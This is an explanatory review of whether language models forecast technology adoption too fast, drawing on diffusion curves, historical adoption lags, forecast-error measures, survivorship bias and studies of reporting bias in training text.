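# Do language models overestimate how fast technologies are adopted?

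## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Technology forecasting means estimating when a new technology will go on sale, how many people will use it by a given date and what will change as a result. People now put these questions to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large collections of text. Writing about technology covers inventions and launches more than products that sold badly or old tools that stayed in use. A model that learned from such writing might have a fast-adoption bias, meaning that it systematically forecasts more adoption, or earlier adoption, than occurs.

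One example question is what share of American households will own a home robot in 2031. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Bank of America research note that counts more than 50 companies building humanoid robots and 150 product launches. One of those companies, 1X, rents out a household humanoid for $499 a month. The crowd forecast for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus, gives a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. YouGov's *Two in five Americans are interested in having a household robot* reports that 38% of Americans would like a robot to help with housework. After reading these sources, a person or a language model could easily estimate that 10% or 20% of households will own one.

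But none of those figures measures ownership. The same bank note puts current market penetration at essentially zero. It forecasts that worldwide shipments for all purposes will grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, and places household humanoids in the 2040s. At a constant annual growth rate, those shipments would total about 2.4 million robots over the five years. Even if every one went to a different American home, fewer than 2% of the country's roughly 130 million households would have one. *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), a Metaculus question with 23 forecasters, gives a higher figure of 3.47 million domestic humanoids before 2031. That would still reach less than 3% of American households under the same unrealistic assumption.

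Even a small predicted share can imply fast adoption. In *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) had two language models rate products on qualities such as usefulness and ease of use, then fitted the ratings to survey data on who owns what. Their projection for 1X's humanoid, the Neo, is 1.04% ownership in 2027 with one model's ratings and 0.44% with the other's. One percent of American households would be 1.3 million robots, about five times the number of humanoids of every make that the bank's figures imply worldwide for 2026 and 2027 together. This evidence does concern adoption, but only indirectly. A regression produced the forecasts from the models' ratings, the shares describe an online survey panel rather than the whole country, and the 2027 outcome is not yet known.

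The answer also depends on what counts as a home robot. *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households* (Siegel, December 2015) reported a Juniper Research forecast that consumer robots would go from under 1 in 25 households to over 1 in 10 by 2020. Around 2021, 14% of US consumers owned a robot vacuum cleaner, according to Interpret's *Robot vacuum cleaners are still mostly for the early adopter tech crowd*. So the forecast roughly held if vacuum cleaners count, but it was far too high if readers pictured a machine that folds laundry.

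### Four steps that can fail separately

The suspicion about language models breaks down into four claims:

1. Text about technology gives novelty more room than it has in ordinary life (an instance of reporting bias, the gap between how often people write about things and how often those things happen).
2. Models absorb the imbalance.
3. Their forecasts err towards fast adoption.
4. The error is larger than the error of good human forecasters.

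Training a model on slanted text doesn't necessarily make its forecasts slanted. The training data also includes sales tables, bankruptcy reports and surveys of what people have at home, and the model may have learned enough from these to make realistic forecasts.

Models could also predict adoption too early for reasons unrelated to technology writing. A model might have a yes bias, a tendency to give too high a probability to whatever event a question names, or it might be optimistic in general. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios in which they had to work out a probability themselves, and found that 14 leaned optimistic and two pessimistic. When the scenario stated the base rate (how often the outcome had occurred in comparable cases), every model reported it accurately and the lean disappeared. The test did not cover adoption, but it does mean that a pattern of premature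 adoption forecasts would not, by itself, show that the training text was the cause.

The comparison with people could also fail, because people may overestimate just as much. Whatley and Agar (2025) use "horizon bias" to mean a cultural habit of overestimating how near technological outcomes are, and suggest that an AI able to form beliefs about its own future would share it. They argue from examples, such as Elon Musk's target date for Mars slipping from 2022 to 2028, and do not give a measured error rate.

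Which claim matters depends on what the reader will use the answer for. Someone deciding how far to discount a model's forecast needs to know whether such forecasts overestimate the speed of adoption, and by how much. Someone trying to fix the model needs to know the cause, and someone choosing between a model and a human forecaster needs to know how their errors compare.

### Invention, launch, adoption, effect, obsolescence

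Invention is the first working version of a technology. Launch is the date a technology first becomes available for use. Adoption is the share of possible users (people, households or firms) that own or use it at a given date, and diffusion is the growth of that share over time. The economic effect is the resulting change in output, earnings or employment. Obsolescence is the decline in an older technology's use, measured by its remaining share of use rather than by the arrival of a rival.

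A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about the next. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argue that "deployment is not diffusion". They note that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also cite a 2021 essay in which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the world of 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction overall, which Kokotajlo conceded.

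Each stage needs its own kind of evidence. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, pairs capabilities with benchmarks, products with uplift studies (experiments on how much a tool helps its users), early adoption with surveys, and the later adaptation of organisations with economic indicators. A benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to survey results five years later. Physical goods also take time to manufacture. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots' capabilities jumped overnight, manufacturers would still need time to build them.

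Denmark supplies the clearest case of wide adoption without the expected effect. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% did so daily. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the difference between users and comparable non-users in earnings and recorded hours centred on zero, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2%. Someone who had predicted in 2022 that most of these workers would try chatbots, and that their pay would move soon after, would have got the first half right. (The gap between 93% and 28% is a warning in itself: "has used" and "uses daily" are different adoption questions.)

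Obsolescence is slower still, at least for vacuum cleaners. Robot vacuums have been sold for about 25 years, but in May 2025 only 15% of Americans owned one, while 48% owned an upright, according to YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*. Half of adults replace a vacuum cleaner only when it breaks. Institutions can be even slower than households to replace old technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology.

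### The adoption curve

Adoption tends to trace an S: slow at first, quick in the middle, slow again when few non-users remain. The logistic curve is the simplest formula with that shape:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here A(t) is adoption in year t, K is the ceiling that adoption approaches, t₀ is the year adoption reaches half of K, and r is the growth rate. While adoption is low, it multiplies by about e^r each year, so r = 0.15 means roughly 16% more users each year.

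If the ceiling is 100%, the formula rearranges to ln(A / (1 − A)) = r(t − t₀). The left side is ln 9 at 90% adoption and −ln 9 at 10%. The difference is 2 ln 9 = ln 81 ≈ 4.39, so going from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/r years. At r = 0.15 per year, that is about 29 years, and doubling r halves the time.

Robot vacuum adoption has grown at close to that rate. The rise from just under 4% in 2015 to 15% in 2025 implies an r of about 0.14, if we treat Juniper's "consumer robots" and YouGov's robot vacuums as the same thing. The surveys show hardly any growth from 2021 (14%) to 2025 (15%). The pollsters may have counted differently, or the ceiling may be far below 100%.

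A forecast can be too fast because r is too high, t₀ is too early or K is too high, and early data barely distinguish the three. If 0.1% of American households own a humanoid robot in 2027 (about 130,000 robots) and the ceiling is 100%, the share in 2031 will be 0.2% at r = 0.15, 0.7% at r = 0.5 and 5% at r = 1. The bank's shipment figures grow at a rate equivalent to an r of about 0.65, which, if sustained, would take adoption from 10% to 90% in under seven years. Extrapolating from the first steep years of a product's sales can easily make a forecast too fast.

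The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, splits buyers into innovators, who adopt at a rate p regardless of what others do, and imitators, whose rate of adoption rises with the share F that has already adopted: dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F). When p = 0, it reduces to the logistic curve, with q in place of r. Vartanova and colleagues note that fitting the model requires a sales record long enough to include the peak year, which a new product lacks. They therefore separate the level of adoption from its change over time, and their method addresses only the level.

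### Measuring the direction of an error

Signed error is the forecast minus the outcome, averaged over questions. If the forecasts are ownership shares, a positive signed error means that they ran fast. If they are dates, the sign flips, because a forecast of 2030 for something that happened in 2035 gives −5 years. Questions about obsolescence flip it too when they ask how much of the old technology will remain. (Some textbooks subtract the other way round, so it is worth checking before comparing results.)

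The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Because the differences are squared, the score does not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. In the invented example below, three products each have a deadline for reaching 10% of households, and only the first meets its deadline.

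| | Outcome | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product 1 reaches 10% | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Product 2 reaches 10% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Product 3 reaches 10% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Signed error | | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Brier score | | 0.127 | 0.127 |

Two forecasters can have the same Brier score even if one expects too much adoption and the other too little, and a planner would want to know the direction of the error. Signed error shows that direction, but it can average out to zero for a forecaster who greatly overestimates how fast robots are adopted and greatly underestimates how fast chatbots are.

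Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of a set of milestones a 40% chance, about four in ten should come true. If only two in ten do, the forecasts overestimate the speed of adoption. Forecasts may be miscalibrated in only one part of the probability scale. Some American weather forecasters have reported a 20% chance of rain when the actual chance was 5%, while their 60% forecasts were accurate. A language model could likewise overestimate only the chances of unlikely outcomes, which include the success of most new products.

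### Who relies on these forecasts

Investors and regulators want adoption forecasts before a product reaches the market because they have to make decisions before there is reliable sales data. An investor ends up paying for idle factories if the forecast is too fast, or missing the market if it is too slow. Investors may also need a different forecast from everyone else. In State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids*, forecasters reviewing their own mistake say they had merged two questions: whether humanoids would work commercially, and whether investors would keep funding the attempt.

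Decisions about training and public services take longer to have an effect. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. Narayanan contrasts this with projections that radiology will grow for decades. A health service that had followed Hinton's advice would now be short of radiologists, who take years to train. Underestimating the speed of adoption also does harm. For example, school leavers may enter an occupation that is about to shrink, or safety rules may arrive after people already have the product in their homes.

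Forecasts vary most widely in AI policy. Humlum and Vestergaard cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. A government might rush through emergency income support if it believes the first forecast, or make no preparations if it believes the second. A policymaker who thinks acting late would do more harm than acting early can still ask for a probability that hasn't been adjusted for that concern, and then choose to act at 10% instead of 50%.

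## How fast technologies spread and how long old ones last

We can't judge whether a forecast is too fast without knowing how fast technologies usually spread. Economists and historians have measured this for a few dozen major technologies, from cotton spindles to 4G phone networks. Their estimates range from two years to well over a century, partly because technologies spread at different speeds and partly because researchers choose different start and end points.

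### From invention to arrival, country by country

Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when each country began to use 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, cars and the internet. Their data cover 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. On average, a country adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, and the median was 35 years. The published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives an average of 45 years. These "adoption lags" end when a technology arrives in a country, so they are only indirect evidence about the share of people who use it. A country can have a short lag for the telephone even if hardly anyone there owns one.

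Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival dates from the shape of later growth. In their model, use of a technology rises steeply just after it arrives and then settles towards a steady trend, so a curve that still bends sharply implies a recent arrival. The path of American steam and motor ship tonnage was already fairly flat early in the data, while Argentina's was steeper and Japan's steeper still. The method dates the arrival of these ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. But it often fails, putting the arrival more than ten years before the invention for 394 of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology with enough data. The averages come from the 836 combinations that gave plausible and precise dates.

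Newer technologies reached countries sooner after being invented. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years after another. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the data, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies for the World Intellectual Property Organization and found an average lag of 41 years. Their averages for individual technologies include these:

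| Technology | Year the clock starts | Mean lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 |

The two-year lag for 4G exaggerates how fast it spread. That lag starts from a commercial launch in Norway, whereas the lag for solar power starts from a silicon cell at Bell Labs and the lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype. The 4G data also count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. And because the data end in 2023, the average leaves out any country whose 4G lag is longer than 14 years.

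The same cut-off shortens the measured lags of other recent technologies, but it can't explain the whole trend. Comin and Hobijn found almost the same acceleration among technologies from before 1950, for which there has been plenty of time to observe long lags. It therefore seems reasonable to expect a new digital service to reach most countries within a decade, but the table gives much less reason to expect that of a machine that people have to build, buy and install.

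A technology can also arrive in a country without being used heavily there. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do, after allowing for later arrival. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the spread of technologies no longer followed a logistic curve when the measure included how much each adopter used them.

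### From a small share to a large one

Anyone forecasting use by households or firms needs a different measure, such as the time a technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its market. Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), collects several such times from earlier research. By this measure, cars took 12 years to replace horses, and synthetic fibres took 58 years to replace natural ones. In the logistic formula, those times correspond to growth rates (r) of about 0.37 and 0.08 per year.

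American factories switched from steam to electric power at a speed between those two. They began using electric motors to drive machinery around 1883. By 1900 the motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive power, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts steam's share at around 80% at that time. Electricity overtook steam by 1920, and by 1929 motors accounted for 78% of capacity. A rise from 5% to 78% in 29 years implies an r of about 0.15, close to the rate for robot vacuum cleaners. These figures are evidence about adoption itself, although they measure the share of machine power rather than of factories.

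Devine explains why factory electrification was so slow in its early years. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. At first, owners replaced the engine with a big electric motor and left the shafts and belts alone. This saved little in a large plant, because big steam engines were fairly efficient and electricity was expensive. In the mid-1890s, manufacturers began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they put a motor on each machine, so they no longer had to line the machines up under a shaft.

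Output per hour worked in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Electricity can't explain all of the speed-up, because much else changed in industry during those decades. But the faster growth came more than 30 years after factories first used electric motors, when owners had begun to reorganise production around them.

In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David used electrification as a precedent for computers. The economist Robert Solow had remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that a technology with very broad uses needs new buildings, equipment, skills, forms of organisation and regulations before it raises productivity, and that putting these in place "typically requires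 decades, rather than years". Some of the investment also goes into approaches that fail, which can hold productivity down for a while.

Electrification is only one case, and software doesn't need a new factory, which are good reasons not to assume that software will also take 30 or 40 years. It is more reasonable to expect some delay, since firms that buy software still have to retrain people and change how they work. David's argument is about economic effects and is of little use for predicting how soon people will start using something.

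### Old technologies that stayed, and some that didn't

The historian David Edgerton argued in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that histories of technology should follow what people actually used rather than when it first appeared. In factory electrification, for example, Devine reports that turning overhead shafts with a single motor had become uncommon by the end of the First World War, but that some older plants kept doing so until the 1960s. Those plants had adopted the electric motor but kept the 19th-century shafts and belts, so someone counting motors would have recorded the transition as complete.

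Forecasters have also overestimated how quickly energy sources decline. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojša Nakićenović modelled the rise and fall of energy sources as a series of logistic curves. Wagenvoort notes that in their model, oil would provide almost none of Britain's primary energy by 2000, but it still provides almost 30%. The forecast of oil's share was therefore roughly 30 percentage points too low. A logistic curve that fits the past well can still predict obsolescence too early.

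Other replacements in Wagenvoort's review were slow from start to finish. Steamships took more than a century to replace sailing ships. After its invention, electric lighting took 70 years to have much impact and another 70 to replace gas. Owners have already paid for their old equipment, and many won't replace it until it wears out, as with the vacuum cleaners in the previous section.

Governments can make old technologies disappear much faster. Coal's share of British electricity fell from 40% in 2012 to under 2% in 2020. One group of forecasters had given a 70% chance that it would be below 5% by 2025 if Britain kept its minimum price on carbon emissions. A forecast based only on how long power stations last would have missed this decline, because the carbon price made coal stations unprofitable to run.

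Scientists have abandoned individual language models faster still. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through about 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025, using an AI classifier to separate papers that used a model to produce a result from those that only mentioned it. The study fitted a curve to the yearly number of papers using each model, then measured the time to peak use and the model's lifespan, defined as how long its use stayed above half of that peak. The average time to peak fell from 4.0 years for models released in 2019 to 1.5 years for those released in 2023, and lifespans were 23% shorter with each later release year.

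The recent figures probably overstate the change a little. Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising, and the recent models among them are likely to last longest. The trend weakened only slightly when she required a longer period of observation, so the omission doesn't account for most of it. The 2023 figure is less reliable than the rest, because a model released that year has only three yearly counts, the minimum needed to fit the curve. Scientists may also keep using an older model without citing it.

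These lifespans are for individual model versions. The scientists were mostly switching from one language model to another, which can mean changing a few lines of code and rechecking the results. The study is therefore good evidence that a particular model will soon lose its users, but it is no evidence that language models will replace older research methods as quickly.

### What early sales can and can't reveal

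Once a product has been on sale for a few years, a forecaster can fit a curve to its sales and extend it. Forecasts that continue the steep early growth tend to be too fast, but those that estimate the ceiling from the same early data tend to be too slow, as Wagenvoort shows with simulations.

Wagenvoort generated artificial logistic curves with a known ceiling K, a growth rate of 0.3 and some random noise, then fitted a new curve to the early part of each one, up to a cut-off point. When adoption A follows a logistic curve, ln(A / (K − A)) rises in a straight line, so a computer tries different values of K and keeps the one that makes the line fit best. Wagenvoort repeated this 10,000 times for each cut-off point.

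When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times its true value, and half of the estimates were between 0.2 and 0.55 times. For a product on course to reach 80% of households that has so far reached 4%, the typical fitted curve would level off at 32% and place the fastest growth about three years too early. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve, and it also appeared with other kinds of noise and another type of S-curve.

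Forecasters can learn a lot about the growth rate from early sales, but very little about the ceiling. Another common fitting method, nonlinear least squares, gave a median estimate of 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times. The median forecast was too low and the average forecast was far too high, so the direction of the error depended on which one a forecaster reported.

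Wagenvoort's proposed correction uses the fitted growth rate and noise to generate artificial curves, measures how far the method underestimates their ceilings, and scales up the original estimate to match. In simulations, this brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling. Applied to real data, the correction projects that world solar capacity will rise from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to about 9,000 in 2030. But the solar data are much noisier than the main simulations, and Wagenvoort warns that the correction works less well in those conditions. The simulations also assume that every product follows its S-curve to the top, so they don't show how often a product starts well and then fails.

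A separate part of the thesis, written with Wagenvoort's supervisors and another colleague, compares 120 historical growth records. The authors find that growth is usually asymmetric, and that it fits a generalised version of the logistic curve:

dA/dt = rA[1 − (A/K)^β]

With β = 1 this is the ordinary logistic curve, which grows fastest at half of its ceiling. The historical records fit best with β at about 2/3. Growth is then fastest at (1 / (1 + β))^(1/β), or 46% of the ceiling, and the rise from 50% to 90% takes about 14% longer than the rise from 10% to 50%. A forecaster who assumes a symmetric curve will therefore expect the last users to adopt somewhat earlier than they do. The curve explained nearly 95% of the variation in the records.

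Long-range forecasts are very uncertain even when the curve fits well. The median forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 80 petawatt-hours a year, comparable to all the useful energy the world consumes now, but the 90% interval runs from 13 to 470. Most of these records measure output, capacity or market share, so they approximate adoption but don't always count users.

### How people's forecasts have gone wrong

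Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, a researcher at the Institute for the Future, holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (June 2026) attributes the short-run error to everyday obstacles that engineers tend to overlook, such as purchasing rules, staff training and incompatible equipment. It attributes the long-run error to the fact that people eventually get past these obstacles and build further products and businesses on the technology. In one of its examples, music file compression worked well in the 1990s, but the record industry spent years in legal battles before subscription streaming changed how people paid for music.

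David describes a similar pattern as "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, in which enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but see the obstacles just ahead poorly. When the benefits fail to appear on time, other people dismiss the technology as hype. This is a plausible account of the arguments over computers in the 1990s.

Neither David nor Digitopoly compares a set of forecasts with what happened. A proper test would calculate signed errors separately for short and long horizons. If Amara's law holds, forecasts would be too high over short horizons and too low over long ones. The law doesn't specify when the short run ends, so whoever runs the test would have to choose a cutoff in advance. The law is also about the effects of technologies, and the result for adoption could be different.

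Wagenvoort suggests that curve-fitting alone could produce Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The simulations support the long-run half, since the estimated ceilings are too low. The short-run half has less support, because Wagenvoort attributes early overestimates to growth rates that are estimated too high, and in the simulations the estimated growth rates were about right.

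Solar power is the clearest case of official forecasts underestimating how fast a technology would spread. Wagenvoort cites studies in which solar forecasts were often 10 to 20 times too low, and reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) repeatedly underestimated solar and wind. Solar's share of the world's electricity rose quickly from about 3% in 2020 to 7% in 2024, though the first silicon solar cell dates from 1954.

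The causes of the error are partly known. Many energy models capped how fast solar could grow or set a minimum price for it. Nearly all the major models assumed that a solar plant would still cost about €1 per watt or more to build in 2050, but the average cost had already fallen just below that by 2019. The modellers could have included this trend, since costs had been dropping by 20–24% with each doubling of cumulative production. Some models produced "what if" scenarios instead of predictions, so an exact signed error is hard to calculate. But that hardly excuses an error in the same direction year after year, especially when governments used the figures to plan.

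AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) raised the opposite concern, judging that forecasts of human-level AI were probably too early by something like decades. People who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, and predictions that something will happen soon are more likely to be published. Both effects are plausible, but AI Impacts estimated their size by judgement, with no outcome to compare the forecasts with. The page predates ChatGPT and is about when human-level AI would be invented, so it offers little evidence about how quickly people will adopt AI now.

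Human forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated how fast technologies spread, so their record doesn't justify applying the same discount to every forecast. Solar modellers assumed limits that turned out to be wrong, and the enthusiasts David describes left out real ones. A language model could learn either habit, since its training text includes both official energy reports and product announcements.

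### The failures that adoption charts leave out

Nearly all of the historical evidence above comes from technologies that succeeded. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries. When cleaning the data, Wagenvoort cut off periods of decline and required a complete S-curve. These choices make sense for studying how successful technologies spread, but using the results to judge whether a new product will take off introduces survivorship bias.

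Suppose companies launch 50 household gadgets in the same year. Five reach 10% of households within ten years, another five reach it later, and 40 never do. A historian then charts the adoption of every gadget that eventually reached 10%.

| | Gadgets counted | Reached 10% within ten years | Apparent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual successes only | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Successes and half of the failures | 30 | 5 | 17% |
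| All launches | 50 | 5 | 10% |

Someone who reads the chart and gives each new gadget a 50% chance of success will expect 25 successes out of 50, but only five will succeed. The signed error is +0.40 and the Brier score is 0.25. If they used the true base rate of 10%, the signed error would be zero and the Brier score would be 0.09. The middle row of the table shows that even an incomplete list of failures removes most of the error.

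The chart also makes adoption look quicker than it is. If the ten successes took an average of nine years to reach 10% of households, nine years is a sensible estimate for a gadget that is certain to reach that level. But a newly launched gadget picked at random will most likely never reach 10% of households.

Data on successful technologies alone are more useful once a product has passed the stage at which most others fail. Solar power was already selling on a large scale in 2015, so the history of other successful technologies was a reasonable guide, and the bigger danger was underestimating how far it would eventually spread. Humanoid robots, which almost no households own, are at an earlier stage, so a forecaster has to multiply the chance that they take off by the share of people who would own one if they did. If that chance is 10% and ownership would then reach 30%, expected ownership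 is 3%, assuming it is close to zero otherwise.

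## How a slant in training text could reach a forecast

Adoption charts leave out most failed products, but newspapers often cover them at length, usually before anyone knows that they will fail. A language model that learns about a product mainly from text written around its launch may learn more about what the makers promised than about how many people ended up using it. How much this matters depends on how lopsided the text is and how much of the imbalance remains after training. None of the experiments described below had a model forecast adoption, so they are evidence only about some of the steps between training text and a forecast.

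### News about cars that few people bought

*Moving beyond alternative fuel hype to decarbonize transportation* (Melton, Axsen and Sperling, 2016) counted New York Times articles from 1980 to 2013 about alternatives to the petrol car. Coverage of electric cars rose from about one article a year in the 1980s to 25 in 1994, after General Motors unveiled a prototype and California ordered carmakers to start selling zero-emission vehicles. The newspaper wrote that "the electric-car future is not far off", but General Motors went on to build only about 1,000 of the production model.

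Hydrogen came next. In 1999, DaimlerChrysler, Ford and General Motors each announced that they would be selling hydrogen cars by 2004. The paper had published less than one article a year about them in the 1990s, but it published 11 in 2003. Its coverage was especially favourable between 2004 and 2007, when the promised cars were already late. Coverage then fell as attention returned to electric cars, and by 2013 almost no hydrogen cars had reached the market.

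This evidence about real adoption shows that heavy coverage can come long before use or without it. It doesn't show that newspapers gave these cars too much space, because Melton and colleagues did not count articles about petrol cars. Electric cars have also sold far better since 2013, so some of the early attention now looks less misplaced.

Launches of novel products also get more coverage than other launches. In *The innovator's media dilemma*, Graf-Vlachy, König and colleagues (2022) studied 155 car launches and 197 camera launches by established manufacturers. Electric cars and digital cameras got more news coverage than conventional models, and journalists disagreed more about them. Pew Charitable Trusts' *When Technology Makes Headlines* (2010) covers 437 prominent technology stories from 52 news outlets over one year. According to the full report from the Pew Research Center, the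 launch of the latest iPhones was the second-biggest storyline, and the release of the iPad was not far behind.

Much of this coverage was critical. Nearly a quarter of the stories in the Pew study presented technology as making life easier, but nearly a fifth were about risks to privacy or children. ITIF's *tech reporting too pessimistic about tech* (2017), from a think tank friendly to the technology industry, reports that clearly positive articles fell from 60% of those coded for 1986 to 16% for 2013. These percentages are rough because they represent only 15 and four articles. Tone is also a poor guide to how fast an article implies a technology will be adopted. A worried story about robots taking over warehouses may suggest faster adoption than a cheerful review of one robot.

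Other kinds of writing are slanted toward older technologies. Graf-Vlachy and colleagues cite Benner's finding that stock analysts paid much less attention to established camera makers' digital products than to their film products. A model trained on both newspapers and analysts' reports would therefore learn from text with conflicting slants.

Everett Rogers, who wrote the standard textbook on the diffusion of innovations, warned that academic research on the subject had a "pro-innovation bias". Researchers tended to assume that people ought to adopt an innovation, and they studied successes more than failures. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Pro-Innovation Bias*, Rogers found the same fault in his own earlier work. A model that used this research to correct the slant in the news could end up with a similar slant.

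### The count that is missing

No one appears to have measured how much of a language model's training text covers technology launches and how much covers ordinary use. RexxInfo's *The Sociology of Technology Adoption* claims that many technologies are discussed most before their real use begins, but its author admits having no numbers for this.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) made a similar count for picture captions, estimating how often they contain information such as the number of objects in the picture. The researchers searched for keywords, then read 100 of the matches by hand to see how many were genuine. In LAION-2B, a very large collection, counting words appeared in 8.8% of captions, but only about 1.7% of captions actually counted something visible. A search for "launch" would need the same check because it would also match rocket launches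 and book launches.

For technology, researchers could start the count with a list of products launched in the same few years, including failures. They would search an open collection of training text for each product and sort a sample of the passages into announcements, reviews, accounts of everyday use and accounts of abandonment. They would give more weight to sources that the developers used more heavily in training.

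The last step would be to compare mentions in the passages with ownership. In the YouGov survey, about three times as many Americans owned an upright vacuum cleaner as a robot, so uprights would get about three times as many mentions if mentions were proportional to ownership. If uprights got half as many mentions as robots, the text would over-represent robots by a factor of about six. Without the ownership figures, it would be hard to say whether a large share of launch stories was misleading.

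### Why people rarely write about ordinary things

Linguists had already found this kind of gap in other subjects. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared nearly four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time". Americans had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often.

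People write about what will interest their readers and leave out what those readers already know, so they rarely mention that a neighbour still owns a kettle. In the example from Gordon and Van Durme that is closest to a product launch, "won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

They also describe how Cyc, a large database of common-sense facts, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period. A model could make the same mistake about old technologies if its training text included only those that succeeded.

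But text also contains indirect evidence of what is normal. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep every day, and "he still doesn't have a smartphone" implies that most people have one. A good enough language model might pick up these implications, which a program that counts phrases would miss.

### Bananas, and what larger models learned

An early test of whether models inherit reporting bias used the colours of everyday objects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked people how often 521 objects come in each of 11 colours, then asked models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa similar questions.

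The models' answers matched the misleading word counts better than they matched people's judgements. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appeared most often beside the object's name in the books gave the right answer 44% of the time. The best text-only model was right 43% of the time.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. Google's PaLM came in three sizes, and after seeing five worked examples, they performed as follows on all 521 objects:

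| Size of PaLM (parameters) | Right colour | Correlation with people's judgements | Correlation with word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 62 billion | 58.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 540 billion | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% on objects with one typical colour. Larger models had evidently learned something about the colour of bananas that the word counts didn't show. Liu and colleagues had to count words in books instead of the models' own training text, so they couldn't rule out that the models had memorised longer passages stating the right colours. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a model must repeat whatever imbalance its text contains.

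Newer work is less reassuring. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) examined colour errors in four small Llama and Qwen models as they described their own internal representations. A larger gap in training frequency was associated with higher odds of a biased answer, but the gap was a weak predictor. Given one biased and one unbiased case, choosing the one with the larger gap would identify the biased case about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

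Kamath and colleagues found the problem in models that handle both pictures and text. Open models scored 54 percentage points below people, on average, on tests of counting, position, negation and the order of events. Larger models, more data and translated captions did not close the gap, but captions written to include the missing information helped.

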